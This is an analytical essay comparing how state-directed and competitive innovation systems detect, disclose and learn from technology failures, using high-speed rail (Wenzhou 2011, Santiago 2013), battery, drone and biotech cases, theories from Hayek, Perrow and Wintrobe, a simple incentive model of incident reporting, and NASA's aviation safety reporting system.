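# How state-coordinated and decentralized innovation systems handle technology safety incidents, and what this suggests for AI

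## What is being compared, and what counts as handling an incident well?

A technology safety incident is an event in which a technology causes harm, such as a train collision, or a failure that could have caused harm but did not, such as a battery fire in an empty car park. Engineers call the second kind a near miss. In some countries, the government agencies that planned a technology and directed money to it also lead the inquiry into its failures. In others, some mixture of manufacturers, regulators, courts, insurers, journalists and specialist investigators does that work. China is the main example of strong state direction, and the United States, Europe and Japan provide most of the contrasting cases. High-speed rail, drones, electric-vehicle batteries and biotechnology all have a history of failures to compare. Advanced AI has a much shorter history, so the older industries are worth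 studying for what they suggest about AI.

Economists use the term innovation system for the institutions that together produce and spread new technology. The OECD's *National Innovation Systems* (1997) lists five definitions and treats none as standard. The oldest, from Christopher Freeman, is "the network of institutions in the public and private sectors" whose activities create, import, modify and spread new technologies. Much of the research on these systems concerns how knowledge moves between firms, between firms and universities, through equipment purchases, and with people who change jobs. None of the five definitions mentions failure, but the concept applies fairly well to safety, because knowledge of a failure has to spread in the same ways to prevent the next one.

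### Who sets goals, pays, owns and investigates

In a state-coordinated system, government agencies set goals, direct resources and supervise the main developers, whoever owns them. In a decentralized system, competing firms make most of the decisions, and regulators, courts, insurers and the press act as checks on them.

China's central agencies publish lists of the industries they favor. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Groenewegen-Lau and Zenglein, 2026) reports that the 2023 list included biotechnology and "new energy vehicles", a category that includes electric cars. The state backs these lists with resources. The government controls the allocation of land, state banks guide credit, and state-owned enterprises guide the allocation of energy and raw materials. Firms compete for these resources in what Schindowski and colleagues liken to a tournament, and a winner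 may gain several of them at once. Chinese officials see this as a complement to the market, and describe the combination as "efficient markets" with a "proactive government".

China and the United States look less different on research spending than that description might suggest, but research spending is a poor measure of state direction. Phenomenal World's *The Visible Hand* (2024) reports that firms pay for about 78 percent of China's research and development and the government for about 19 percent. The American federal share was about 21 percent in 2021 and 67 percent in 1964, so by this measure the United States was far more state-directed during the space race than China is now. However, Chinese firms have reason to overstate their research spending, because it earns them tax credits, and research budgets leave out cheap land, credit and public investment in companies. Greeven (2026),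 a professor at the business school IMD, notes that China had more than 1,700 state-backed venture funds by 2024, which had raised roughly $670 billion.

The most important difference for safety is probably who investigates. The *铁路交通事故应急救援和调查处理条例* (2007), a regulation from China's cabinet, the State Council, governs the country's railway accident investigations. The State Council or a department it authorizes forms the investigation team when an accident kills 30 or more people, and the central railway authority does so when one kills 10 to 29. The members come from government departments, the police and disciplinary bodies, and the team must invite prosecutors to take part. It has 60 days to report on the worst accidents and 30 days for the next grade, not counting time for technical tests. Its report becomes the basis for compensation and punishment.

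The general rules for industrial accidents follow the same pattern. The State Council's *Regulations on the Reporting, Investigation and Handling of Work Safety Accidents* (2007) include both drawing lessons and determining liability among the aims of an inquiry. Article 25 of the full Chinese text, *生产安全事故报告和调查处理条例* (2007), requires investigators to establish the causes, assign responsibility, propose punishments and recommend preventive measures.

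Many other countries have an independent investigator establish the causes of serious transport accidents, separate from the operator, the regulator and the prosecutor. The best known, the National Transportation Safety Board in the United States, cannot punish anyone or write rules, and it often takes a year or more to report. Chinese inquiries are much faster. On 17 April 2025 a freight train derailed in northeastern China and one person died. According to GMT8 Press (2025), the National Railway Administration announced the outcome of its investigation 29 days later, on 16 May. The administration also regulates the railways, so it would have had to report its own failure if lax supervision had contributed to the derailment.

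### A lead agency at work: high-speed rail

Chinese leaders call the most concentrated form of state direction the "whole-nation" or "whole-of-nation" approach. Groenewegen-Lau (2024), in *Whole-of-Nation Innovation*, traces it to the nuclear weapons and missile programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which a single commission under Mao Zedong oversaw. The Communist Party revived the idea in 2019 to overcome the country's dependence on foreign technology, and in 2023 it set up a new central commission to run it. In practice, the approach is looser than its name suggests. Groenewegen-Lau found no authoritative list of top priorities or of the organizations in charge of them. Other scholars tried to reconstruct the list of priorities and arrived at around 50 technologies, too many for any real concentration of resources.

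High-speed rail comes closer to the ideal. Before 2004, Chinese manufacturers could not build trains that ran faster than 200 kilometers an hour. By 2022, China had 42,000 kilometers of high-speed line, about 61 percent of the world's total. Chen and Tang, in *When China's Industrial Policy Works — and When It Doesn't*, credit this to the Ministry of Railways, which served as a "pilot agency", a lead agency with enough authority to make everyone else cooperate.

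The ministry's power began with its control over purchasing. In 2005 it merged 41 local railway bureaus into 18 regional ones and took back their right to buy equipment, making itself the country's only buyer of trains. It then ruled that only joint ventures with Chinese companies could supply them, and it refused to pay where it judged that the Chinese partner had not mastered the foreign technology. Siemens, Alstom, Kawasaki and Bombardier all took part. In the negotiations with Siemens, the price of a train fell from 350 million to 250 million yuan, and the fee for technology transfer fell from €390 million to €80 million. At home, the ministry limited the competition to three manufacturers, set technical targets for them to compete on, and allowed them a net margin of about 15 percent so that they could afford research. With the science ministry, it also linked them with 25 universities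 and 11 research institutes.

The conventional car industry had no agency with that kind of authority. Chen and Tang describe how the lead role passed from a voluntary trade association to a state company, then to a division of the planning commission, and in 2008 to a department of the industry ministry. None of these could overrule a provincial government. When Beijing tried to concentrate production in a few firms, local governments set up their own carmakers anyway, and the city of Wuhu founded Chery in secret. China had roughly 120 carmakers between 1994 and 2014, and they weakened each other's position by bidding against one another for foreign technology. A decade after the first national car policy, foreign companies still accounted for about 80 percent of engine output.

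The contrast rests on only two industries, which is too little to support Chen and Tang's claim that a strong lead agency is a necessary condition of success. Their own list of Chinese world leaders includes the battery maker CATL, the electric-car maker BYD and the drone maker DJI, none of which grew up under anything like the Ministry of Railways. These cases better fit Groenewegen-Lau's narrower conclusion that concentrated direction works where there is an established technology to copy, as with satellites or fast trains, while electric vehicles and digital platforms owed much more to private entrepreneurs. Chen and Tang also class China as an "East Asian developmental state" in the line of Japan and Taiwan, but Naughton (2021), in *The Rise of China's Industrial Policy, 1978 to 2020*, lists that idea among three misconceptions to set aside.

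Chen and Tang count an industry as successful if it reaches the technological frontier and exports advanced products, so a ministry could meet both tests with a poor accident record. The same concentration of authority also affected accident investigations, though this lies outside their argument. The Ministry of Railways was the "railway authority" in the accident rules until 2013, when the government split it into an operating company and a regulator. The ministry planned the lines, chose the trains, ran the network, and investigated all but the worst accidents on it.

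### Differences of degree

"State-coordinated" and "decentralized" are two ends of a scale, and few industries sit at either end. DJI, the world's largest drone maker, is a private Chinese firm. So is Xiaomi, which makes phones and, more recently, electric cars with driving software. Most Chinese AI developers are private too, and Groenewegen-Lau places AI among the fields that depend on company initiative. Competition between Chinese firms can be harsher than anything in the West. Greeven describes price wars that drove dozens of weaker electric-car makers out of business. In Europe, the German, French and Spanish states own their national rail operators.

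The table places the four industries on this scale. The entries for state direction are rough judgments, and each row covers a lot of variety.

| Industry | Where | Ownership | State direction | Who investigates failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed rail | China | State-owned operator and train makers, many private suppliers | Strong: one dominant buyer sets the specifications | State Council team for the worst accidents, otherwise the railway authorities |
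| | Europe, Japan | Mostly state-owned operators in Europe, largely privatized ones in Japan; private train makers | Moderate: public funding and safety rules | Specialist accident investigation bodies |
| Drones | China | Private | Moderate: official promotion, tight control of airspace | Manufacturer, aviation authority, police |
| | United States, Europe | Private | Light on products, tight on airspace | Manufacturer, aviation regulator, independent investigator in serious cases |
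| Electric-vehicle batteries | China | Mostly private battery makers; private and state-owned carmakers | Moderate to strong: subsidies, land, credit, standards | Manufacturer, fire service, product-safety regulator |
| | United States, Europe, South Korea | Private | Moderate: subsidies and standards | Manufacturer, vehicle-safety regulator, independent investigator in a few cases |
| Biotechnology | China | Private and state-owned firms, public hospitals and universities | Moderate to strong: a listed national priority | Drug regulator, health authorities, special official teams |
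| | United States, Europe | Private firms, public and private universities | Light on goals, strict on trials and approval | Drug regulator, trial-monitoring boards, universities |

In these rows, the type of owner does not predict the type of investigator. European railways combine state ownership with separate investigators, while private battery makers in China answer to official ones. Rail is the best case for studying the effect of an independent investigator, because the state is a large owner in both systems. Drones are a weak test of state direction, since DJI sells much the same aircraft in China and the United States.

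### Measures of a good response

Detection is the point at which someone able to act learns of a failure. The time to detection runs from the first sign of the fault in use until that point, so it continues if a mechanic notices a crack but cannot stop the trains. Laws on reporting usually govern what happens after detection. Under the State Council regulations on industrial accidents, a manager must notify the authorities within one hour of hearing of an accident, and each level of government then has two hours to report it to the next. These deadlines are demanding, but they apply only to events that cause death, injury or direct economic loss. They don't cover near misses that cause none of these, although such events warn an industry of a fault before it does harm.

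Disclosure means telling regulators, other developers, or the public what is known about a failure. Regulators can then order repairs, other developers can check whether their designs have the same fault, and the public can stop using the product, sue, or press for a change in the law. A company may tell one of these groups promptly and never tell the others, so the comparison needs a separate disclosure date for each.

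Correction is a change that removes the cause of the failure. Both its speed and its reach (the share of affected systems that receive it) matter. A recall (a formal campaign to repair, update or withdraw a product) can begin within days and still miss many owners. An over-the-air update (a software change sent remotely to products already in use) can reach nearly all of them overnight, but it may only mask a hardware fault.

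Suppose a supplier sells the same defective battery cell to two carmakers. One of them traces a fire to the cell within three weeks, informs the regulator, and replaces the packs in 95 percent of its cars by the end of the season. It has detected the fault quickly and corrected it quickly and widely. But if nobody tells the other carmaker, its cars will keep catching fire. There has then been little safety learning, which means using one failure to prevent similar ones, including in other organizations.

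The hardest of these things to establish is whether a lesson spread. The absence of a second disaster proves little when disasters are rare. Better evidence is a revised technical standard, a design change at a competitor, or a new inspection routine that cites the original failure. Even this evidence is incomplete, because some lessons spread through conversations and job moves, and the OECD acknowledges that informal contacts between firms are harder to measure than formal agreements. Simple incident counts are worse evidence because they omit undisclosed incidents, which makes a secretive system look safer than it is. Beijing has faced a similar problem in industrial policy. Groenewegen-Lau explains that it judges companies partly by their exports because it does not trust local data on their performance. Foreign customers provide an outside check on whether a car is competitive, but there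 may be no such check for an unreported brake failure.

Learning is also separate from transparency, the openness of the record to outsiders. Chen and Tang describe engineers at a train maker in Changchun who faced repeated fractures in newly imported wheel technology. Professors at Southwest Jiaotong University modeled the forces involved and helped the engineers correct the design. That repair needed good data and the right experts, but the engineers could have made it without telling passengers. Chinese law requires the authorities to publish how they handled an accident, except for anything secret, but an agency could meet that duty by publishing a list of the people it punished. An engineer at another company would learn almost nothing from that list about what broke.

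## Why might state direction or competition help or hinder learning from failure?

People in the depot or workshop who know about a failure must be able and willing to tell those who can act on it. Economists and political scientists developed theories of both problems, ability and willingness, long before anyone applied them to batteries or AI. Neither state-coordinated nor decentralized innovation systems are better at solving both.

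### What a central body can and cannot know

The best-known argument against central direction comes from Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts on which an economy runs never exist in one place. Many are what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine stands idle or who is good at a certain job. Sending such facts to a central board requires turning them into statistics, which lumps together items that differ in ways that may matter. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

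Hayek's point that statistics leave out local detail was about allocating resources, but it also applies to safety. A mechanic may notice that one batch of bearings runs hot after rain. If a ministry receives only a count of bearing faults, it loses the useful details, which are the batch and the rain. The headquarters of a large private company has the same problem, so the argument is as much against distance from the work as against government.

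Other parts of Hayek's essay support the case for central planning. He conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, and working out why a bearing overheats takes that kind of knowledge. The price system, his mechanism for spreading knowledge, is also poorly suited to safety. In his example, tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economize without needing to know why. But a carmaker whose rival has had a battery fire needs to know what caused it. The rival's share price may fall, but that doesn't show which part of the cell failed. Hayek therefore gives good reason to expect that people close to a product will notice its faults first, but much less reason to expect that a market will spread the explanation.

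A central body can do better than separate operators at spotting a shared fault and getting it fixed everywhere. Suppose ten railways each have one odd brake failure a year. Each may reasonably attribute its own failure to chance, but a body that receives all ten reports will see a pattern. If it also has authority over the operators, it can halt every affected train and require the same repair without waiting for ten boards to agree. China's government slowed high-speed trains across the country after the fatal collision near Wenzhou in 2011.

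How much this authority helps depends on the technology. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, the sociologist Charles Perrow sorts systems by two properties. A system is tightly coupled if its steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure soon causes others. It is complex if its parts can interact in ways its designers did not foresee. Tightly coupled systems need central decisions, because there is no time to confer and only the people at the top can see the whole. In complex systems, operators need to make decisions locally, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Some systems have both properties, and Perrow thought it difficult, perhaps impossible, to control them centrally and locally at once.

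Perrow's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where four failures occurred together. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four on its own. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours in had not taken a fresh look at the problem. Perrow also found that designers and managers like central control, so risky systems tend to have too much of it.

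Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, consider Perrow's view too pessimistic. They say the only engineering remedy he examines is redundancy, or adding backups, which does make a system more complex. Engineers can often loosen the coupling instead. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct mistakes. A railway or a fleet of cars might do the same by leaving detection to local staff, keeping a central power to stop everything, and building in enough slack that this power is seldom needed.

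Perrow also left room for redesign, and he later put more weight on it. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he recommends modular systems, in which a failure in one unit stays there, and favors many independent producers over a few integrated ones. When a state imposes a single design, any flaw in the design or in its official repair exists everywhere. Competing designs limit the damage, but less so if the competitors all buy cells or chips from the same supplier.

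### Bad news in a hierarchy

A minister may sincerely want to know about faults and still not hear of them. Wintrobe (1998), in the chapter *The Dictator's Dilemma*, gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities that held music contests began sending him every available prize, and he decided that only the Greeks really listened to music. A ruler who can punish people cannot tell whether their praise reflects admiration or fear, and he learns less as their fear grows. In a later summary of his theory, Wintrobe (2001) starts from this insecurity about support to explain how dictators behave.

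Wintrobe wrote about political loyalty, which is harder to check than technical facts. An inspector can measure a crack regardless of the crew's political loyalty. But the inspector has to know where to look, and much of that knowledge comes from staff whose promotion depends on good results.

*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) turns Wintrobe's argument into a mathematical model. In the model, a popular ruler always sees signs of support, and an unpopular ruler sees them with a probability that rises as the regime becomes more repressive. The same arithmetic applies to safety reports. Suppose that half of a railway's depots have a serious fault and that the sound ones always file a clean report. If faulty depots file a clean report 20 percent of the time, a clean report means an 83 percent chance that the depot is sound. If fear raises that 20 percent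 to 90, the chance falls to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent chance without any report.

In the model, however, the danger to the ruler depends on how harsh his regime is. In a mild regime, he can believe what he sees. In a very harsh one, he disregards it and mobilizes his security forces anyway, because they are already at hand and easy to deploy. Between these extremes, he may trust the applause and lose power, as the Romanian leader Nicolae Ceaușescu did in 1989. The safety equivalent of mobilizing is to inspect every depot without waiting for a report. A state with enough inspectors could find faults this way even if nobody reported them. But it would pay for many unnecessary inspections, and inspectors might also hide faults to protect their careers.

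Reporters can supply some of the same information more easily. In *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin suggest why some autocracies have fairly free newspapers. A free press helps a ruler see which officials perform badly, but it also lets citizens learn of the ruler's own failings. A ruler who needs a productive economy has more reason to accept that risk than one who lives off oil and can tolerate bad officials. In their data on many countries over time, the media were less free where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies.

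That finding concerns press freedom in general, so applying it to accidents is partly guesswork. A government that depends on manufacturing, as China's does, might let reporters expose negligence at a depot or a local battery plant but stop them if the story implicated a ministry.

### Who should establish the cause

An agency that promotes a technology has a stake in what an accident inquiry finds. After a rail accident, for example, hiring a new driver or improving training costs the railway less than replacing the signaling, and a finding against the signaling also embarrasses whoever chose it. *Accidents, Normal* gives "interested" investigations as one reason why preventable accidents continue, and notes that the blame usually falls first on the people at the lowest level. At Three Mile Island, operators were blamed for cutting back the high-pressure water injection, as they had been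 trained to do. An American company ran that plant, so the problem is not limited to government agencies.

This is the main reason for giving the job to an independent investigator, but there are others. A regulator that approved a design will be slow to find fault with it. Witnesses speak less freely in front of prosecutors, and China's railway rules require investigation teams to invite prosecutors. Perrow also points out that investigators often blame an accident on the conditions they find at the site, without visiting plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Some other condition may have made the difference. An investigator who works for a single operator usually can't make that comparison, because it takes access to many operators.

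An independent body like the National Transportation Safety Board works slowly and cannot order repairs. The argument that independence helps is also stronger than the evidence for it. Perrow relies on well-chosen accidents and does not count how often independent inquiries find deeper causes than internal ones do.

### What competition exposes and what it hides

Under competition, several groups benefit from finding a fault in someone else's product. A rival can win customers, a lawyer can win damages, and a reporter gets a story, and none of them needs an official's permission to look. If four such groups search independently and each has a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden defect, the chance that at least one finds it is 59 percent. The real chance is lower, because the groups often depend on the same leaked document or former employee.

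A company has reasons to keep quiet about its failures. A frank internal memo about a defect may become evidence in court, and a lesson learned at great expense would help competitors for free. Lessons may also fail to spread when no one wants to hide them. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes the crash of TWA Flight 514, which hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too soon. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

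Competition can also weaken the checks that are supposed to come with it. *Accidents, Normal* describes petrochemical companies that gave their most dangerous maintenance work to contractors with inexperienced staff. The industry's safety statistics left out the contractors' deaths, so the plants looked safer than they were. Insurers should have a strong interest in preventing losses, but Perrow describes a large reinsurance company that found it could earn more by moving premiums between currencies. It hired more traders, cut its property inspectors, and encouraged the remaining inspectors to sign up overly risky properties. The company lost less from the extra fires and explosions than it made on the currencies.

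Nuclear disasters have occurred at both state-run and privately run plants, including Chernobyl under the Soviet state and Fukushima under the utility TEPCO. Perrow attributes both disasters to management failures rather than to unforeseeable interactions. TEPCO admitted 20 months after the 2011 accident that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis.

### A simple model of reporting

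A manager who discovers a fault can report it or say nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the manager loses R by reporting the fault and loses C if concealment comes to light, which happens with probability p. A purely self-interested manager reports when R is less than pC.

Suppose a manager would lose 10 units by reporting an incident and 50 if caught concealing it, and the chance of being caught is 10%. The expected loss from concealment is then 5, so the manager does better by staying silent. If better monitoring raises the chance of being caught to 40%, the expected loss from concealment rises to 20 and the manager reports. Even if the chance stays at 10%, immunity that cuts the loss from reporting to 4 also leads the manager to report, because 4 is less than 5.

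Harsher punishment does not reliably stop managers from hiding faults. If the penalty for a reported fault (R) is 10 and the chance that a hidden fault is discovered (p) is 0.1, any penalty for hiding it (C) above 100 would be enough to make reporting the better choice. But a government that is angry about accidents tends to raise both penalties, and a manager who reports still faces R. If C starts at 50 and both penalties double, R is 20 and the expected penalty for hiding the fault (pC) is 10, so the manager still does better by staying silent.

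The model also suggests that self-interested managers are most likely to hide near misses, the events from which an industry could learn with the least harm. A near miss leaves no wreckage and often prompts no complaint, so p is low, whereas p is high for a crash because investigators will come whatever the manager does.

State direction and competition affect every term in the model. An official may lose a promotion for reporting an incident and go to prison for concealing it. A company may face a recall for reporting and far larger damages for concealment. Inspectors can raise p in a state-directed system, and the press and the courts can raise it in a competitive one. The model can't rank the two systems without figures for a particular industry, but it can show what a proposed reform would change. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) recommends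 protection for whistleblowers, which lowers R for an employee, and legal safe harbors for outside evaluators, whose work raises p.

The model leaves out several influences on reporting. Many people report a dangerous fault because they don't want anyone to die, even when they would gain by staying silent. Others haven't noticed the fault, so no incentive will make them report it. Managers may also misjudge p, or expect to change jobs before anyone finds out. The model also treats the firm as a single manager, although an engineer may gain from reporting a defect while the company loses.

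### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted airlines and pilots to report near misses. Pilots had little reason to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. The FAA therefore paid NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened on 15 April 1976.

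Under the FAA circular now in force, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), anyone involved in aviation may report an actual or potential problem. The form has a strip with the reporter's identity, so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy and deletes any other details that could identify the people involved, according to an earlier FAA circular. The analysts include active and retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. If they see a hazard, they send an alert to whoever has the authority to correct it. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable database.

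Two legal protections lower the cost of reporting. A federal regulation, quoted in a presentation by NASA (2021), bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. The FAA may still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from radar data, and here the second protection applies. It can record the violation, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the reporter meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* sets out for drone operators:

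- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

In the model, the first protection lowers R, and the waiver works like insurance for the reporter. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude often can't know whether anyone noticed. Reporting protects the pilot if someone did, and the 10-day limit makes it risky to wait and see. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with names attached, so the immunity mostly covers near misses, where the temptation to stay silent is greatest.

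The system also avoids part of Hayek's objection. Pilots and mechanics describe events in their own words, which keeps the local detail that statistics lose, and a central staff reads the accounts together. By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

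NASA runs the program it is praising here, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the totals don't measure how often things go wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that staff do not verify the reports. Participation is uneven too. Of the 8,846 reports received in February 2026, airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 and mechanics sent 260.

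The design has spread within the United States, where NASA runs a similar system for railroads. It may fit manufacturers less well. A pilot who reports mainly risks a penalty that the FAA can waive, but a carmaker with a faulty battery faces the cost of replacing thousands of packs, which no regulator can waive without leaving the fault in place.

### What evidence would separate the arguments

Under-reporting makes incident counts unreliable, and a rise may reflect more candor rather than more failures. Comparing two records of the same events, such as a depot's internal log and its report to the ministry, is more useful. Internal records can also show whether a government knew about a fault and kept quiet in public or, as Wintrobe's argument predicts, did not know about it.

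| Argument | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People on the spot know most (Hayek) | Frontline staff or users notice faults first, and summaries for headquarters omit the key detail | Central monitoring repeatedly finds faults that local staff missed |
| One authority can correct everything | Every affected operator stops and repairs within days, including those that had no accident | Known faults keep running, or rival firms correct theirs just as fast and as widely |
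| Fear keeps leaders ignorant (Wintrobe) | Reports to superiors are rosier than local logs, and the gap shrinks when penalties for bad news fall | Superiors received accurate reports and withheld them from the public |
| Autocrats use the press to watch officials (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin) | Reporters may expose local failures, but censors step in when the trail leads upward | Censors treat local and central failures alike |
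| Self-investigation misses deep causes (Perrow) | Independent inquiries into similar accidents more often find faults in design or management | Internal inquiries find the same causes and lead to the same changes |
| Competition exposes faults | Rivals, courts or reporters reveal a defect before the maker does | The maker hides a defect for years, or rivals go on selling products with the same fault |
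| Incentives govern reporting | Reports of near misses rise after immunity or closer monitoring, with no rise in accidents | Reporting stays flat because staff had not recognized the faults |

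## How did railways respond to fatal high-speed train accidents?

China and Spain have the two longest high-speed rail networks in the world. The state owns the track in both countries, so they differ mainly in what happens after a crash. In China, government officials lead the inquiry and censors try to steer the coverage. In Spain, technical investigators, a judge, the police and the press all look into the crash, and they don't always reach the same conclusion.

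### The collision near Wenzhou

On the evening of 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China. Four cars fell more than 20 meters to the ground. The collision killed 40 people and injured at least 192.

Railways use track circuits to keep trains apart. An electric current runs through the rails of each section of line to a receiver. When a train enters the section, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, and the signaling system treats the section as occupied. If a fuse blows or a wire breaks, the current should also stop reaching the receiver. Trains then stop for an empty section, which delays them but does not endanger them. Engineers call equipment that behaves this way fail-safe.

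The equipment at Wenzhou failed in the dangerous direction. During a storm with up to 50 lightning strikes a minute, a fuse blew in a trackside signal assembly, the LKD2-T1, and a section of track appeared empty even with a train standing in it. Railway Gazette, a trade magazine, summarized the sequence from the official report:

1. A station technician noticed three malfunctioning signals but missed a fourth, which wrongly showed green.
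2. The dispatcher, who was handling at least ten trains, had heard about the defective signals. He let train D3115 go ahead and told its driver to proceed by sight, below 20 km/h, if he met a red light.
3. The automatic protection system stopped D3115 on the faulty section. The driver tried to override it and could not reach the dispatcher by radio.
4. The control center's display showed the section as clear, so the dispatcher allowed a second train, D301, to proceed.
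5. After more than seven minutes, the driver got D3115 moving. It entered the next section, where the track circuit worked, and reappeared on the display.
6. The dispatchers saw the danger and tried to radio the driver of D301. Less than a minute after D3115 had reappeared, D301 hit it at 99 km/h.

At Wenzhou, as at Three Mile Island, several small faults combined and the staff trusted misleading instruments. But the most important fault by far was a basic design flaw in the signaling equipment, which showed the track as empty when its fuse blew. Engineers could probably have found the flaw by pulling the fuse in a workshop.

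### From lightning to design flaws

Soon after the crash, workers broke up wrecked carriages with excavators and buried them near the viaduct. Chinese media and internet users reacted angrily. The Communist Party's propaganda department reportedly told news organizations not to send reporters to the scene, not to report too often, and not to link the crash to the development of high-speed rail. Many outlets, including some state-owned ones, ignored these orders. Lawyers in Wenzhou were told not to represent the victims' families, because the accident was "a major sensitive issue concerning social stability". The city's judicial bureau later apologized and blamed the wording on the local lawyers' association.

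The press orders partly fit the theory of Egorov, Guriev and Sonin that autocrats tolerate reporting on local failures but not on their own. Reporters could cover the Wenzhou crash as long as they didn't mention the national rail program. The theory does less to explain why so many editors disobeyed.

Early official accounts blamed lightning for stopping the first train. Lightning could not explain the collision, because the signals should have protected a stationary train whatever had stopped it. On 28 July, five days after the crash, a Beijing research institute that designed railway signals announced that the equipment had a design flaw and that the institute would "shoulder responsibility". A company facing large damages claims would probably have spent longer consulting its lawyers before admitting a flaw. The pressure on lawyers in Wenzhou was bad for the families, but it may have made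 this admission less costly.

The government had promised a full report in September but published it on 28 December, 158 days after the crash. The report was franker than the delay had suggested. The investigators found "serious design flaws" in the signaling and train control equipment as well as poor management, and included recorded conversations between the drivers and the dispatcher. They held 54 people responsible, including Liu Zhijun, the railways minister during the construction boom.

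Officials went much further than blaming the technician and the dispatcher, which is where Perrow's argument about interested investigations would predict they stop. They probably did so for two reasons. With 40 dead, the inquiry fell to the State Council rather than the Ministry of Railways. Liu was also easy to blame because the government had dismissed him for corruption five months before the collision.

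However, Railway Gazette noted that the report lacked some technical details and did not indicate whether similar problems existed elsewhere. That was the first thing any other railway with the same equipment would have needed to know.

### Fifteen years without a repeat

The authorities acted across the whole network within weeks. They immediately dismissed three senior officials of the Shanghai Railway Bureau and began a two-month national safety campaign on 26 July. On 10 August they suspended approvals of new high-speed lines. They also cut the top speed of the slower class of high-speed trains from 250 to 200 km/h, and by 28 August they had slowed the remaining 350 km/h services between Shanghai and Hangzhou to 300 km/h. The government broke up the Ministry of Railways in 2013.

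Few other countries could have slowed so many trains so quickly. But D301 was traveling at only 99 km/h, so high speed did not cause the collision. Lower speeds shorten braking distances and give staff more time to react, but they don't repair a signal assembly that shows an occupied track as clear. The public record covers the speed cuts in much more detail than how many faulty units engineers found and when they replaced them.

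Since then, no crash on China's high-speed network has killed large numbers of passengers, even as the network grew from about 8,500 kilometers in mid-2011 to 42,000 by 2022. In June 2022 a high-speed train hit a landslide and derailed at Rongjiang, in Guizhou province, killing the driver.

This record is unusual compared with Spain's. Spain has about 4,000 kilometers of high-speed line, and its high-speed trains have had three crashes with dozens of deaths since Wenzhou. By a rough calculation, China would have had about 14 such crashes by 2022 at the same rate per kilometer. The comparison makes China look better because Spain was chosen for having had crashes. Japan's bullet trains, which run under largely privatized companies with a separate accident investigator, have not lost a passenger in a collision or derailment since service began in 1964.

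Secrecy is unlikely to explain China's low number of fatal crashes. The authorities could not keep the Wenzhou crash quiet in 2011, and a crash with dozens of deaths would be no easier to hide now. However, outsiders have no reliable count of near misses. It is also hard to credit the response to Wenzhou with all of China's safety record since then, because most Chinese high-speed lines are less than 15 years old. By comparison, the line between Madrid and Seville, where two of the three Spanish crashes happened, opened in 1992.

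### Santiago and Spain's accident commission

On 24 July 2013, a train derailed on a curve near Santiago de Compostela, in northwestern Spain, at more than twice the speed limit. The death toll is usually given as 79, although questions in the European Parliament put it at 81. The train belonged to Renfe, the state-owned operator, and the track to Adif, the state-owned infrastructure manager.

Spain already had a specialist investigator, the Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios (CIAF). Since 2004, European law had required each member state to have a permanent investigative body independent of the track manager, the train companies and the regulator. According to Railway Technology, CIAF held the driver solely responsible. He had braked too late, but an inquiry into deeper causes would also have examined why the safety of everyone on board depended on one person remembering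 to brake.

Other institutions did not accept CIAF's answer. According to a parliamentary question, *Spain's CIAF rules out an independent investigation into the Angrois accident* (European Parliament, 2024), the European Union Agency for Railways concluded in 2016 that the inquiry had not been independent. In 2017 the judicial investigation charged the former safety chiefs of Adif and Renfe, though it later dropped the case against Renfe's. CIAF still refused to reopen its inquiry in February 2024, saying there was no new evidence to draw lessons from. That same month, *Steps taken by Spain's Partido Popular Government in the Alvia case* (Miranda, 2024) raised a journalist's allegation that the Partido Popular government had pressed the EU to play down its criticism.

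People doubted CIAF partly because it belonged to the transport ministry and the minister appointed its members. Five of the seven had made their careers at Renfe or Adif, according to the news site Russpain. Their backgrounds alone do not prove bias, because few people in Spain could learn how a railway works anywhere else. CIAF accepted some outside scrutiny in November 2024, when investigators from Belgium, Britain and the Czech Republic visited it for a review organized through the EU railway agency (ERA). But the terms printed in ERA's *Peer Review Report* (2025) made the review CIAF's property, and nobody could publish it without CIAF's written consent.

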